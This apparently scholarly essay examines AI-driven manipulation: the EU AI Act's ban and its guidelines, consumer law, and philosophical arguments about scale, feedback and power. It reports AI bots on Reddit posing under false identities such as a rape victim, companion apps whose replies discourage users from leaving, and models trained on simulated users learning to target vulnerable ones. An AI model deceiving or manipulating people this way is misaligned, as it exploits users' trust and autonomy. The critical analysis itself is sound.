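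The forum's users had agreed to hear opposing arguments, but not to take part in an experiment or to debate software posing as a rape victim. The invented identities would be deceptive even if every argument were sound, because readers may reasonably give extra weight to someone who claims to have lived through what she describes. Velez and colleagues also hid their chatbot's instruction, but their participants had agreed to join a study and knew they might encounter persuasive material.

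The Reddit experiment is very weak evidence of how persuasive the bots were. They received 137 "deltas", which posters award to comments that changed or seriously challenged their views. That is about 8 per cent of the bots' comments, but the rate means little unless we know how often similar comments by people earn deltas. Visitors to this forum have also volunteered to have their minds changed, so their responses are a poor guide to how other people would respond. And because the comments combined arguments with false life stories, we can't tell from a delta which of the two influenced the poster. The experiment does show that a small team could run such bots for months on a forum devoted to careful argument.

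### Where "engineering" is an apt word

Behavioural engineering requires an operator to adjust an intervention based on its results, so whether "engineering" is the right word depends partly on how quickly and accurately the operator can see those results.

| Aim | Largest effect in the field or closest experiment | How the operator sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing political views | 0.05 points on a five-point scale after eight weeks | By asking people |
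| Getting people to vote | 0.39 percentage points | From public records, after the election |
| Getting people to buy | About 5 more purchases per 100,000 for the beauty products, if matching caused them | From sales, almost immediately |
| Keeping people in a conversation | 82 more seconds than a neutral reply | From the app itself, immediately |

The term "engineering" fits political opinion worst. A chatbot company can't observe what its users think about basic income unless it asks them, and the chatbot in the eight-week experiment did not learn from the weekly surveys. Velez and colleagues instead measured and adjusted users' exposure to the subject. Before the experiment they refined the instruction until the chatbot mentioned basic income often and naturally, and halfway through they changed the home page to create more opportunities for it to do so. They roughly doubled the number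 of people who saw the subject mentioned, but this didn't give them much control over what anyone thought.

Facebook's effort to get people to vote is an intermediate case. It chose the behaviour, intervened and measured the result, but an election is over in a day and the voting records arrive too late to adjust anything before the next one. In online sales, by contrast, a platform can show an advert, see who buys, and change who sees it within hours. "Engineering" fairly describes how the platform works, even though nearly everyone who sees the advert ignores it, but the word shouldn't suggest the certainty that Zuboff attributes to these methods.

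In principle, the term "behavioural engineering" best fits efforts to prolong use. The operator of a companion app writes or trains the companion, controls everything on the screen, sees immediately whether the user stays, and can try again at the next goodbye. The operator could easily test ten farewells and keep the one that holds people longest. The findings of De Freitas and colleagues don't show that any of the five apps did this. The replies that discouraged users from leaving may have come from optimisation, from developers' instructions or as a by-product of training, and only the companies' own records could settle which.

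## Legal attempts to define manipulation

A regulator could demand a companion app's records to find out whether the company had tested ten different replies to users who say goodbye. The regulator would still need a rule about which replies are illegal. An official has to decide whether to fine the company even in borderline cases, which philosophers can leave open.

The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, contains such a rule. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI practice that meets four conditions at once:

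1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
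4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for using manipulative techniques banned by the EU's AI Act can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques. Officials can consult the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, but only the courts can settle what the terms mean.

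### What the clauses have in common with the definitions

Several of the clauses resemble philosophical definitions of manipulation.

| Clause | The Commission's reading | Nearest philosophical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | People remain unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects them | Hidden influence |
| Purposefully manipulative techniques | Techniques that undermine autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities | Playing on a weakness |
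| Deceptive techniques | False or misleading information that is meant to deceive people or does deceive them | Trickery |
| Objective or effect | Nobody has to intend the distortion | Manipulation without intention |
| Material distortion | People become substantially less able to make informed and autonomous decisions | Subverting someone's reasoning |
| Significant harm | Serious physical, psychological, financial or economic damage | None, since harm bears on whether manipulation is wrong, not on what it is |

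The law joins three kinds of technique with "or", so it avoids some familiar counterexamples. The Commission says the ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. These can include open guilt trips, which are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Pressure that causes no mistake, such as a threat to sulk that a user sensibly gives in to, probably falls outside the ban because it doesn't impair the user's ability to make an informed decision.

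The word "purposefully" is misleading. According to the Commission's guidelines, which cite a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a system can use purposefully manipulative techniques even if no human intended it to, for example because it learned them from its training data or because they earned approval in training. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", however, a provider that took appropriate precautions against significant harm has not broken the rule. This is close to Marcia Baron's view that recklessness is enough for manipulation, except that the legal test is a lack of precautions rather than a reckless state of mind.

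The ban's last condition, significant harm, fits poorly with the reasons behind the ban. The Commission appeals to human dignity and objects to systems that reduce people to "mere tools", which sounds like Kant. But it also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and says the ban does not cover it. The chatbot arguably treats its users as tools, but it is allowed because it is unlikely to do them significant harm. In practice, then, the ban protects people's autonomy only when they also risk significant harm.

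### Lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't apply to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Persuaders may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but they must be open about the system's objectives and give people relevant and accurate information. A company is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions and offers higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The second case resembles Zuboff's example of a BUY button that appears at the end of a run.

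Consent can also matter. In the Commission's view, an app that teaches a language subliminally isn't manipulative if users know how it works and freely agree to use it. That seems right, and it implies that people need to understand the method but don't need to notice each stimulus.

Some of the Commission's other signs of persuasion are less convincing. It writes that persuasion aligns both parties' interests, but an honest appeal for famine relief costs the donor money and benefits someone else. It also treats compliance with other laws as a sign that a practice is persuasion. This may be reasonable evidence, but a guilt trip can comply with every data protection rule, and an honest argument can be sent to an illegally obtained mailing list. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, similarly states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves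 harmful manipulation.

### How far "subliminal" stretches

The Commission's original 2021 proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) objected that nobody can say exactly what "subliminal" covers. One of her examples is a KFC commercial with a dollar bill hidden in the lettuce of a chicken burger. Viewers could see the bill but mostly didn't look for it, so it was arguably unattended rather than subliminal. The term also creates a practical problem, because once a viewer reports seeing a hidden image, the advertiser can reply that it wasn't subliminal.

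*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) compares two definitions. Under the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if people are unaware of the stimulus itself. The Commission's early example was an inaudible sound that keeps a lorry driver at the wheel for longer than is safe. A ban on such stimuli would achieve little, since their effects seem to fade within about a tenth of a second and to trigger only actions that people already intend. Under the broad definition, which Bermúdez and colleagues prefer, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects.

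The final law deals with part of this criticism. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the Commission's reading of "subliminal" is now almost the same as the broad definition. The Commission even counts misdirection as subliminal, although the person can see everything on the screen.

But the broad definition covers a great deal. Bermúdez and colleagues describe how Uber discouraged drivers from logging off by telling them, for example, that they were $6 away from earning $40. The driver reads the whole message, and it is true, but she may not realise that an arbitrary target makes stopping feel like a loss. They also count messages selected through repeated A/B testing and personalisation as subliminal, because readers don't know how the company chose them. By that standard, a health service that tests six truthful letters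 about vaccination might be using a subliminal technique.

Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, reply that a subliminal technique is illegal only if it also distorts behaviour and causes harm, and that the vaccination letters do neither. On this reading the letters are legal, but the legality of influence depends almost entirely on distortion and harm, and very little on whether the technique is subliminal.

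### Individual weaknesses and gradual change

Tegan Cohen also argued that the draft was aimed at the wrong danger. In her view, AI adds the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in one person's decision-making. The neighbouring ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the Commission, loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, though exploiting it may violate Article 5(1)(a). Officials would normally consider how a technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but the Commission allows them to consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This partly answers Cohen's complaint, as long as officials can find out what the system showed that person.

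Gradual change is harder to deal with. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a post about the draft law on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that recommenders can change people's preferences while learning them. The post exaggerates when it claims that people "don't stand a chance" against such systems, since field experiments have often found small effects. But gradual change is possible, and the final law isn't well suited to it. Suppose a recommender gives someone a taste for gambling videos over two years. When she picks one tonight, she may know all the relevant facts and choose what she now wants. To apply the ban, an official would have to argue that the system impaired her decisions earlier, while the taste was forming, and that she would have developed differently without it.

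The Commission leaves some room for this argument. It mentions effects on how people form values and opinions, and recognises that psychological harm can build up over time. A stricter rule might also ban beneficial influence, such as that of a good maths tutor. The OECD post instead proposes requiring informed consent for experiments that materially alter people's behaviour. This requirement would apply directly to behavioural engineering, whether or not it changes people's preferences. It would also apply to the vaccination letters, though asking recipients for consent might change how they respond.

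### What the harm threshold leaves out

The draft law covered only physical and psychological harm. Tegan Cohen objected that manipulating voters could damage democracy without harming any individual voter in either way. The final text covers significant harm more generally, and the Commission includes financial and economic damage. A manipulated vote still fits none of the Commission's main categories of harm well. A separate EU regulation on political advertising covers some voter manipulation. It allows online political advertisers to target people only with personal data that those people have provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose.

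The OECD post argued that the law should also recognise harm to people's time and autonomy, but neither is on the Commission's list of main harms. A companion app would therefore probably not violate Article 5(1)(a) by once delaying someone's goodbye with a hint that there is more to say. The Commission does count addiction-like dependence on a companion app as a possible significant harm, so giving the same hint every night for a year might contribute to a violation.

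One reply is that a ban with such large fines should be narrow, a view the Commission shares. Other laws apply to lesser cases. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and a misleading or aggressive practice can break it just by being likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms already regulate manipulation strictly. This reply works well for shoppers, but less well for people whom an AI manipulates outside any purchase or platform.

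Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that since 2 December 2026 Article 5 has also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The new text applies the word "manipulates" to images. Officials can enforce this ban by looking at the image and asking whether the person consented, without estimating how anyone would otherwise have behaved. The ban on manipulating people has no such simple test, and there seems to be no well-known enforcement case yet showing how officials will apply it.

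### Rules about arrangements

Article 5(1)(a) leaves cases like the online newspaper's nine-click cancellation page to other laws. A reader who gives up at the fifth click may fully understand her options, and the price of a subscription is hardly a significant harm.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses such designs more directly. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm. The Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. However, the article doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and an online newspaper probably doesn't count as a platform under the Act. The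 Commission says manipulative interface designs can also violate the AI Act if an AI system uses them and significant harm is likely.

In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 regulates online sellers without using the concept of manipulation. A seller who keeps charging a customer until they cancel must disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

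The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sued Amazon under this act in 2023. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel online. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

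In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the six-click cancellation process was simple enough.

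The FTC described Amazon's designs as manipulative, but the duty to provide simple cancellation applies whether or not they were. A forty-minute cancellation process isn't simple, even if the company honestly announces how long it takes, so a court needn't decide whether the company is manipulating its customers.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Companies can get around specific rules like this one by inventing designs that the rules don't mention. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein argues for a more general right not to be manipulated. He defines manipulation roughly as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He thinks lawmakers don't need a definition that handles every case and can start with the worst practices, such as hidden charges and subscriptions that people never knowingly agreed to. He compares these to theft,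 because they take people's money or time without real consent.

Tegan Cohen criticised an earlier definition by Sunstein, which counts influence as manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection. She thought the word left too much to subjective judgment, and that regulators need precise criteria. Her complaint would be serious if officials could fine any company whose influence seemed insufficiently respectful. It matters less if the approximate definition only guides legislators in choosing which practices to ban, since companies would then have to follow the list of banned practices rather than the definition. But the right not to be manipulated would then do little against a new trick until it was added to the list. Letting courts apply the right directly would fix this, but it would also create the uncertainty that worries Cohen.

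### Whether the law recognises orchestration

None of these laws treats orchestration as a separate category. The AI Act and Article 25 can both apply to the way people's options are arranged, but only if the arrangement deceives or manipulates people or impairs their decisions. The American act regulates one such arrangement regardless of its effect on people's reasoning, but only for subscriptions and similar charges.

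The warehouse company that releases its day shifts only after the night shifts are full would therefore probably not violate any of them. It tells Ana the truth, and she makes an informed decision, so Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply, even if an AI system chose the release times by experimenting on thousands of workers. A rule against this practice would have to come from employment law and specify what workers are entitled to, such as equal access to day shifts, but it wouldn't need to mention manipulation.

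## Whether scale and precision change the moral category

The warehouse company could run its schedule for forty workers with a noticeboard. With an AI system, it could run the same schedule for four million, try different release times on each of them, and learn from every response. Many people would find this more disturbing than the noticeboard. Using the AI system might be a new kind of wrong, or the old kind done more often and more skilfully.

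### Old mechanisms, used more often

The view that nothing changes in kind fits what Jongepier and Klenk call aggravating factors. One is personalisation. They compare it to gaslighting, which works so well partly because the gaslighter knows the victim's weak points. A company with a detailed profile has the same advantage, gained in a new way. Two other factors are opacity and "flow", the smooth absorption that designers aim for. A runner may know that her smartwatch is meant to steer her but not think about it while trying to beat her record. They also include lack of user control, since people usually have to accept a device with its tracking or go without it. They point out that this lack of control can sometimes protect people, because a profile that users can't correct is less accurate.

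These factors don't make a technology manipulative by themselves. A care robot for someone with dementia may work better if it is smooth and slightly opaque. Jongepier and Klenk therefore recommend also looking at the values and business model of the organisation behind a system.

*On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023) concludes that manipulation through AI is "not qualitatively different" from manipulation between people, though it may be more likely and more severe. The paper also describes "digital manipulation" as a new type, but the type differs from others mainly in its technology. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* similarly finds it implausible that machine recommendations inherently undermine autonomy, and attributes the concern to contingent factors such as opacity.

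This view explains why most online tricks have familiar counterparts. A countdown clock on a website works much like a market trader shouting that he has only two left. But doing more of the same thing can sometimes give people a new reason to complain. Suppose a man owns one of a town's fifty wells and sells water to his neighbours. If he buys the other forty-nine, every sale can continue as before, at the same price, but the townspeople can now complain that they all depend on him, which they couldn't when he owned one well.

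Influence might be similar. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, observe that Othello had Emilia to expose Iago, whereas people manipulated online often can't tell who did it, and feel powerless or tired instead of angry. Any difference in kind may depend more on who can be held responsible than on how the influence works.

### Precision and control

*Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* defends a difference in kind, describing algorithmic techniques as "different from any form of persuasion humans can possibly exercise". Software can collect more information about a person than any human could, find connections that a human would miss, and produce a profile that is in some ways better than the person's knowledge of herself. An argument from precision to a new moral category could go as follows:

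1. With enough data, an operator can predict how a particular person will respond to each possible message or arrangement.
2. An operator who can predict this can choose whichever one produces the behaviour the operator wants.
3. Someone whose behaviour an operator can produce at will is under that operator's control.
4. Controlling someone is different in kind from persuading them or manipulating them in the everyday way.

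The inference from prediction to control is weak, because a seller might know for certain that nothing will get Janice to buy a boat. To control her choice, the seller would have to be able to get her either to buy one or not to. Researchers could test for control by using the best available personal data to steer half of a group towards an option and the other half away from it, then counting how many people chose as intended. Existing experiments give little reason to expect anything close to control. Personal profiles added less than half a point, on a 100-point scale, to AI's effect on political opinions.

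In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) rejects a version of this argument about attention, which he calls the control argument. According to this argument, well-designed apps and advertisements capture people's attention automatically, people can't prevent this, and losing control of their attention for long periods harms them. White objects that it relies on an outdated division between attention that people direct and attention that a bright or sudden stimulus attracts. Psychologists have found that people's past experiences, motives and feelings also affect what they notice, and that these influences don't fit neatly into either category.

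White also argues that targeted advertising mostly doesn't work. Drawing largely on a book by Tim Hwang, he reports that about a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental, and that in one 2009 study about 8 per cent of users produced 85 per cent of the clicks. Most of those clicks came from loyal customers, who would probably have bought the product anyway. When banner advertisements first appeared in 1994, 44 per cent of viewers clicked on them, but now fewer than 1 per cent do.

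The advertising figures are the better objection, although they concern older technology. The attention research shows that the usual division is too simple, but it does not show that people control their attention. In an experiment White cites, participants unknowingly learned to associate a colour with earning money, and the colour later slowed them down in a task where it was irrelevant. White uses this result to support his theory, but it also looks like a small loss of control.

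Newer systems are more persuasive than banner advertisements. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. But more than half still didn't support the position after talking to the AI. The AI's advantage came from how much information it supplied, not from knowing each person well.

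An influence that always works is not necessarily control. If Ms Hale's proof of Pythagoras's theorem convinces every pupil who follows it, she still doesn't control them, because a faulty proof would not have convinced them. Precision therefore doesn't make an influence manipulative, but it can make manipulation worse. Benn and Lazar plausibly hold that manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves the person with a much worse option.

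Benn and Lazar also describe a more modest problem with precision. If a company advertises one product to two people in conflicting ways, each might resist if they learned what the other was told. Benn and Lazar consider it objectionable to hide this from them, but not a cardinal sin. They add that most targeted advertising selects an audience for a product and doesn't tailor the message.

### White's alternative: simplified values

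White thinks that automated influence harms people by changing what they value. He uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple, usually numerical version of a value replaces the richer original. Someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier may end up caring mainly about her step count, and someone who joins Twitter to make friends may end up caring mainly about followers. Value capture can lead to value collapse, in which people attend only to what the simplified value covers and so stop noticing experiences that would show them what it leaves out. They can still pay attention to other things, but they no longer have much motivation to.

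White finds this both in how companies measure people and in how they influence them. A mental health app may judge its success by how often people open it, which is a poor measure of whether they are getting better. An advertiser that associates being "cool" with its shoes may change what people think is cool, even if hardly anyone clicks on the ad. White can therefore explain how advertising might do harm even though most advertisements fail to sell anything.

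Supporting the theory requires evidence that people's values narrow, and narrow more than those of similar people who use these products less. An experiment in which a colour slows a visual search is very far from showing this. Value capture can also happen without AI or even a computer, as when pupils come to care only about their marks.

Value capture isn't always manipulation either. The fitness tracker counts steps accurately and needn't trick or pressure anyone. It may still reduce its owner's autonomy if autonomy means responding to reasons, because she stops responding to some reasons that concern her health. White's theory is therefore best understood as identifying a different harm, which manipulation can cause but which can also occur without it.

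### Half a percentage point among 20 million people

Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a practice. An interactional criticism is that one party wrongs another, who has a claim of her own against it. A structural criticism is that many interactions together produce something objectionable, such as a bad distribution of power or knowledge, even though no individual has a claim to a particular distribution. They think the structural criticism of automated influence is stronger, because targeted advertising usually has little chance of changing what any one person does, and that person usually has little at stake.

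They call the effect on populations "stochastic manipulation". The operator is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour but can still change the behaviour of a group. In an invented example, a platform shows a message to 20 million people, each with a 40 per cent chance of voting. The message raises that chance by half a percentage point, which is close to the effect of Facebook's message with friends' faces. The expected number of voters rises from 8 million to 8.1 million, since 0.005 × 20 million = 100,000.

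Nobody can say who the extra 100,000 are. If the message put nobody off, 1 in 81 voters voted because of it, and they may not know it themselves. But the platform can estimate the total by withholding the message from another 200,000 people, chosen at random. About 80,000 of them would vote, give or take a few hundred, compared with about 81,000 if they had seen it. Outsiders who know only that 8.1 million people voted can't make this comparison.

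The same calculation applies to an honest reminder of the election date. A large total effect therefore doesn't make an influence manipulative, and "stochastic manipulation" is a misleading name unless something else is wrong with the influence. Benn and Lazar try to show that something else is wrong by arguing that stochastic manipulation exploits weaknesses in how groups make decisions, especially people's failure to coordinate. For example, each shopper may benefit from choosing products with Amazon's Prime badge, but together their choices concentrate power in one company and put its competitors out of business.

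This seems to be a collective action problem rather than manipulation. A cheap supermarket can put a town's small shops out of business in the same way, and few people would say that it manipulated its customers. If Amazon misled shoppers about the badge, that would be manipulation even if only one shopper saw it.

Benn and Lazar also argue that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong individuals, because an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect. Their argument compares three people:

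- Beth, whom a manipulator was almost certain to influence, and did
- Bill, whom a manipulator had little chance of influencing, but did
- Carl, whom a manipulator had the same small chance of influencing, and didn't.

Benn and Lazar think a failed attempt is almost as wrong as a successful one that had the same chance of success, so Carl's complaint is nearly as strong as Bill's. If Bill's complaint were as strong as Beth's, Carl's would be nearly as strong too, which is hard to believe. They conclude that Bill's complaint is weaker than Beth's.

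One could instead deny that Carl's complaint is nearly as strong as Bill's. Suppose a fraudster sends a false email to a million people, expecting to fool ten, and one of the ten loses her life savings. Her complaint seems about as strong as that of someone the fraudster was sure to fool, and much stronger than that of people who deleted the email. Benn and Lazar's conclusion is more plausible when each person has little at stake, as in most advertising, but the small stakes may explain its plausibility better than the small probability does.

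Influence at scale can also do damage when it doesn't work. Benn and Lazar compare the fear that other voters are being manipulated to the suspicion that some neighbours are Cylons, the humanlike robots in *Battlestar Galactica*, which in their example a central controller can reprogram. It is hard to argue in good faith with people who might be under an opponent's control. The worry is reasonable, but exaggerated warnings about AI could cause such suspicion as easily as AI itself.

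### Feedback without a view of reasons

A system that adjusts itself according to its results doesn't need to distinguish good evidence from bad. It keeps whatever works, and Klenk thinks this indifference to reasons makes it manipulative. Someone could argue that its influence differs in kind from a person's, because even a dishonest person usually has some idea of what a good reason would be. Iago, for example, knows that a misplaced handkerchief proves nothing.

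Supporting this argument would require evidence that deployed systems choose their methods this way and that nothing else constrains them. Language models trained on simulated users have learned to target the vulnerable ones, but that doesn't show that commercial systems do the same. Carroll and colleagues concluded only that we "cannot rule out" that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

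People were also choosing persuasive messages by their results long before AI. Market traders can keep whichever patter sells the most and teach it to their apprentices without anyone asking why it works. AI differs from this in degree, though the differences are large. It makes the process faster and cheaper. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, compare a system that writes many possible replies and picks the most persuasive to a politician with a team of speechwriters. They also point out that a doctor who encourages a patient to exercise may not see him again for months, while an AI can check in as often as is most effective and adjust its messages using its experience with every other patient.

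A more basic objection is that selection by results can favour good reasons. A system that submits mathematical proofs to a checking program and learns from those that pass will get better at producing valid proofs, even though its designers never told it what makes an argument good. The same can happen when a system learns from people's responses, to the extent that people can recognise good reasons. What the system measures also matters, since a shoe seller that counts only the shoes customers still want after a month may drop the countdown clock.

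The argument about feedback bears more directly than the other three on whether an influence is manipulative, but it succeeds only if Klenk is right that indifference to reasons is enough for manipulation. If manipulation requires trickery or pressure, feedback produces it only when it happens to find a trick or a form of pressure that works. Feedback can then make matters worse, because nobody has to think of the trick, so nobody is prompted to feel ashamed of it.

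### Power that nobody can check

The power argument does not depend on how any single influence works:

1. The operator of a system can significantly affect what a large population does.
2. The people affected can't compare what each of them was shown or find out what difference it made.
3. They therefore can't hold the operator to account.
4. Power over people who can't hold its owner to account is illegitimate, even if the owner uses it well.

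The evidence it requires is much easier to find than evidence of control. An effect of half a percentage point is enough in a close election, as long as the operator can produce it and outsiders can't check for it.

Benn and Lazar call the result a crisis of legitimacy. The companies' only claim to legitimate power is that users have consented, and Benn and Lazar think individual consent does little to justify that power. This seems right, because a user who clicks "I agree" can accept terms for herself but not for everyone else the company affects. They also think personalisation makes it harder for users to organise, because each user sees a different version of the internet and thinks of herself as negotiating alone. As an example of unaccountable power, they cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when executives at Apple and Google, not elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public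 health when using location and contact data.

Burtell and Woodside expect AI to shift persuasive power towards those with money, data and technical experts. They also warn that people's beliefs could come to depend on the small group that runs the most persuasive systems. Exceptional human speakers may not do much to offset this. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, and the highest was four points below the AI's average. These results apply to text conversations, and people may do better face to face.

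Precision may matter to the power argument even if it adds little to persuasion, because it makes influence harder to examine in public. Newspaper owners and broadcasters have also long influenced millions of people without answering to them, but everyone who buys a newspaper can read the same front page, and a rival can quote it and reply. If a platform shows each of 20 million people something different, they have no common text to criticise. A public archive of every message and who received it would remove much of this difference, though it would raise privacy problems and wouldn't show how well the messages had worked.

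It is harder to say who should have the power instead. Benn and Lazar think that giving governments the same access would be even worse, and that competition among smaller companies could lead to a race to the bottom. Burtell and Woodside consider allowing only a few trusted governments or companies to use powerful persuasive systems. That might reduce fraud but would concentrate persuasive power even further.

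The power argument identifies a wrong other than manipulation. *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* combines power, intention and indifference to users' autonomy in its definition of algorithmic manipulation. Keeping them separate is clearer, because the man who owns all fifty wells may be honest with his customers and they would still have reason to object to his power over them.

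### Honest persuasion at scale

Suppose a charity believes that a tax on sugary drinks would save lives, and runs a chatbot that discusses the tax with 20 million voters. The chatbot tells voters who funds it and what its goal is. It makes only true and relevant claims, acknowledges when a voter has made a good point, and uses no personal data. It adds 100,000 votes in favour, and the tax passes by 60,000.

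The chatbot seems to persuade rationally about as well as a human campaigner could. This seems to hold even by the standard in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which people should also authentically endorse their new beliefs.

The chatbot fits its answers to each voter's questions, as a good doctor does with a patient's, so the precision argument doesn't count against it. Scale means only that good arguments reached many people, which would normally be welcome.

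Feedback is more of a problem. If the charity tests true arguments and keeps those that win the most votes, the chatbot may never mention the best argument against the tax unless a voter raises it. A barrister is also one-sided, but the court hears the other side too. The charity could require the chatbot to present the best objection every time, even if this loses votes. Its willingness to do so is a reasonable test of how much it cares about giving voters reasons.

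*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises another objection. If AI manufactures agreement through persuasion, people may miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. The paper's principle is that AI should "enhance how citizens reason, not influence what they conclude". The two are hard to separate, because someone who learns a good new reason will often change her conclusion. A voter may also learn more from arguing with a chatbot for ten minutes than from reading a leaflet. The objection is stronger if people come to rely on chatbots to think for them and gradually get worse at thinking, but that would be a reason to worry about helpful, neutral chatbots too.

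The power argument still applies. If opponents of the tax can't afford a comparable chatbot, the result may depend more on money than on which side has the better case. This resembles the familiar objection to unequal campaign spending, and it doesn't imply that the charity manipulated anyone. If both sides have equally good chatbots and publish what they say, there is much less to object to. But both might rent their chatbots from the same company. That company could decide a close vote by making one side's chatbot slightly less persuasive, even if both chatbots told voters only the truth.
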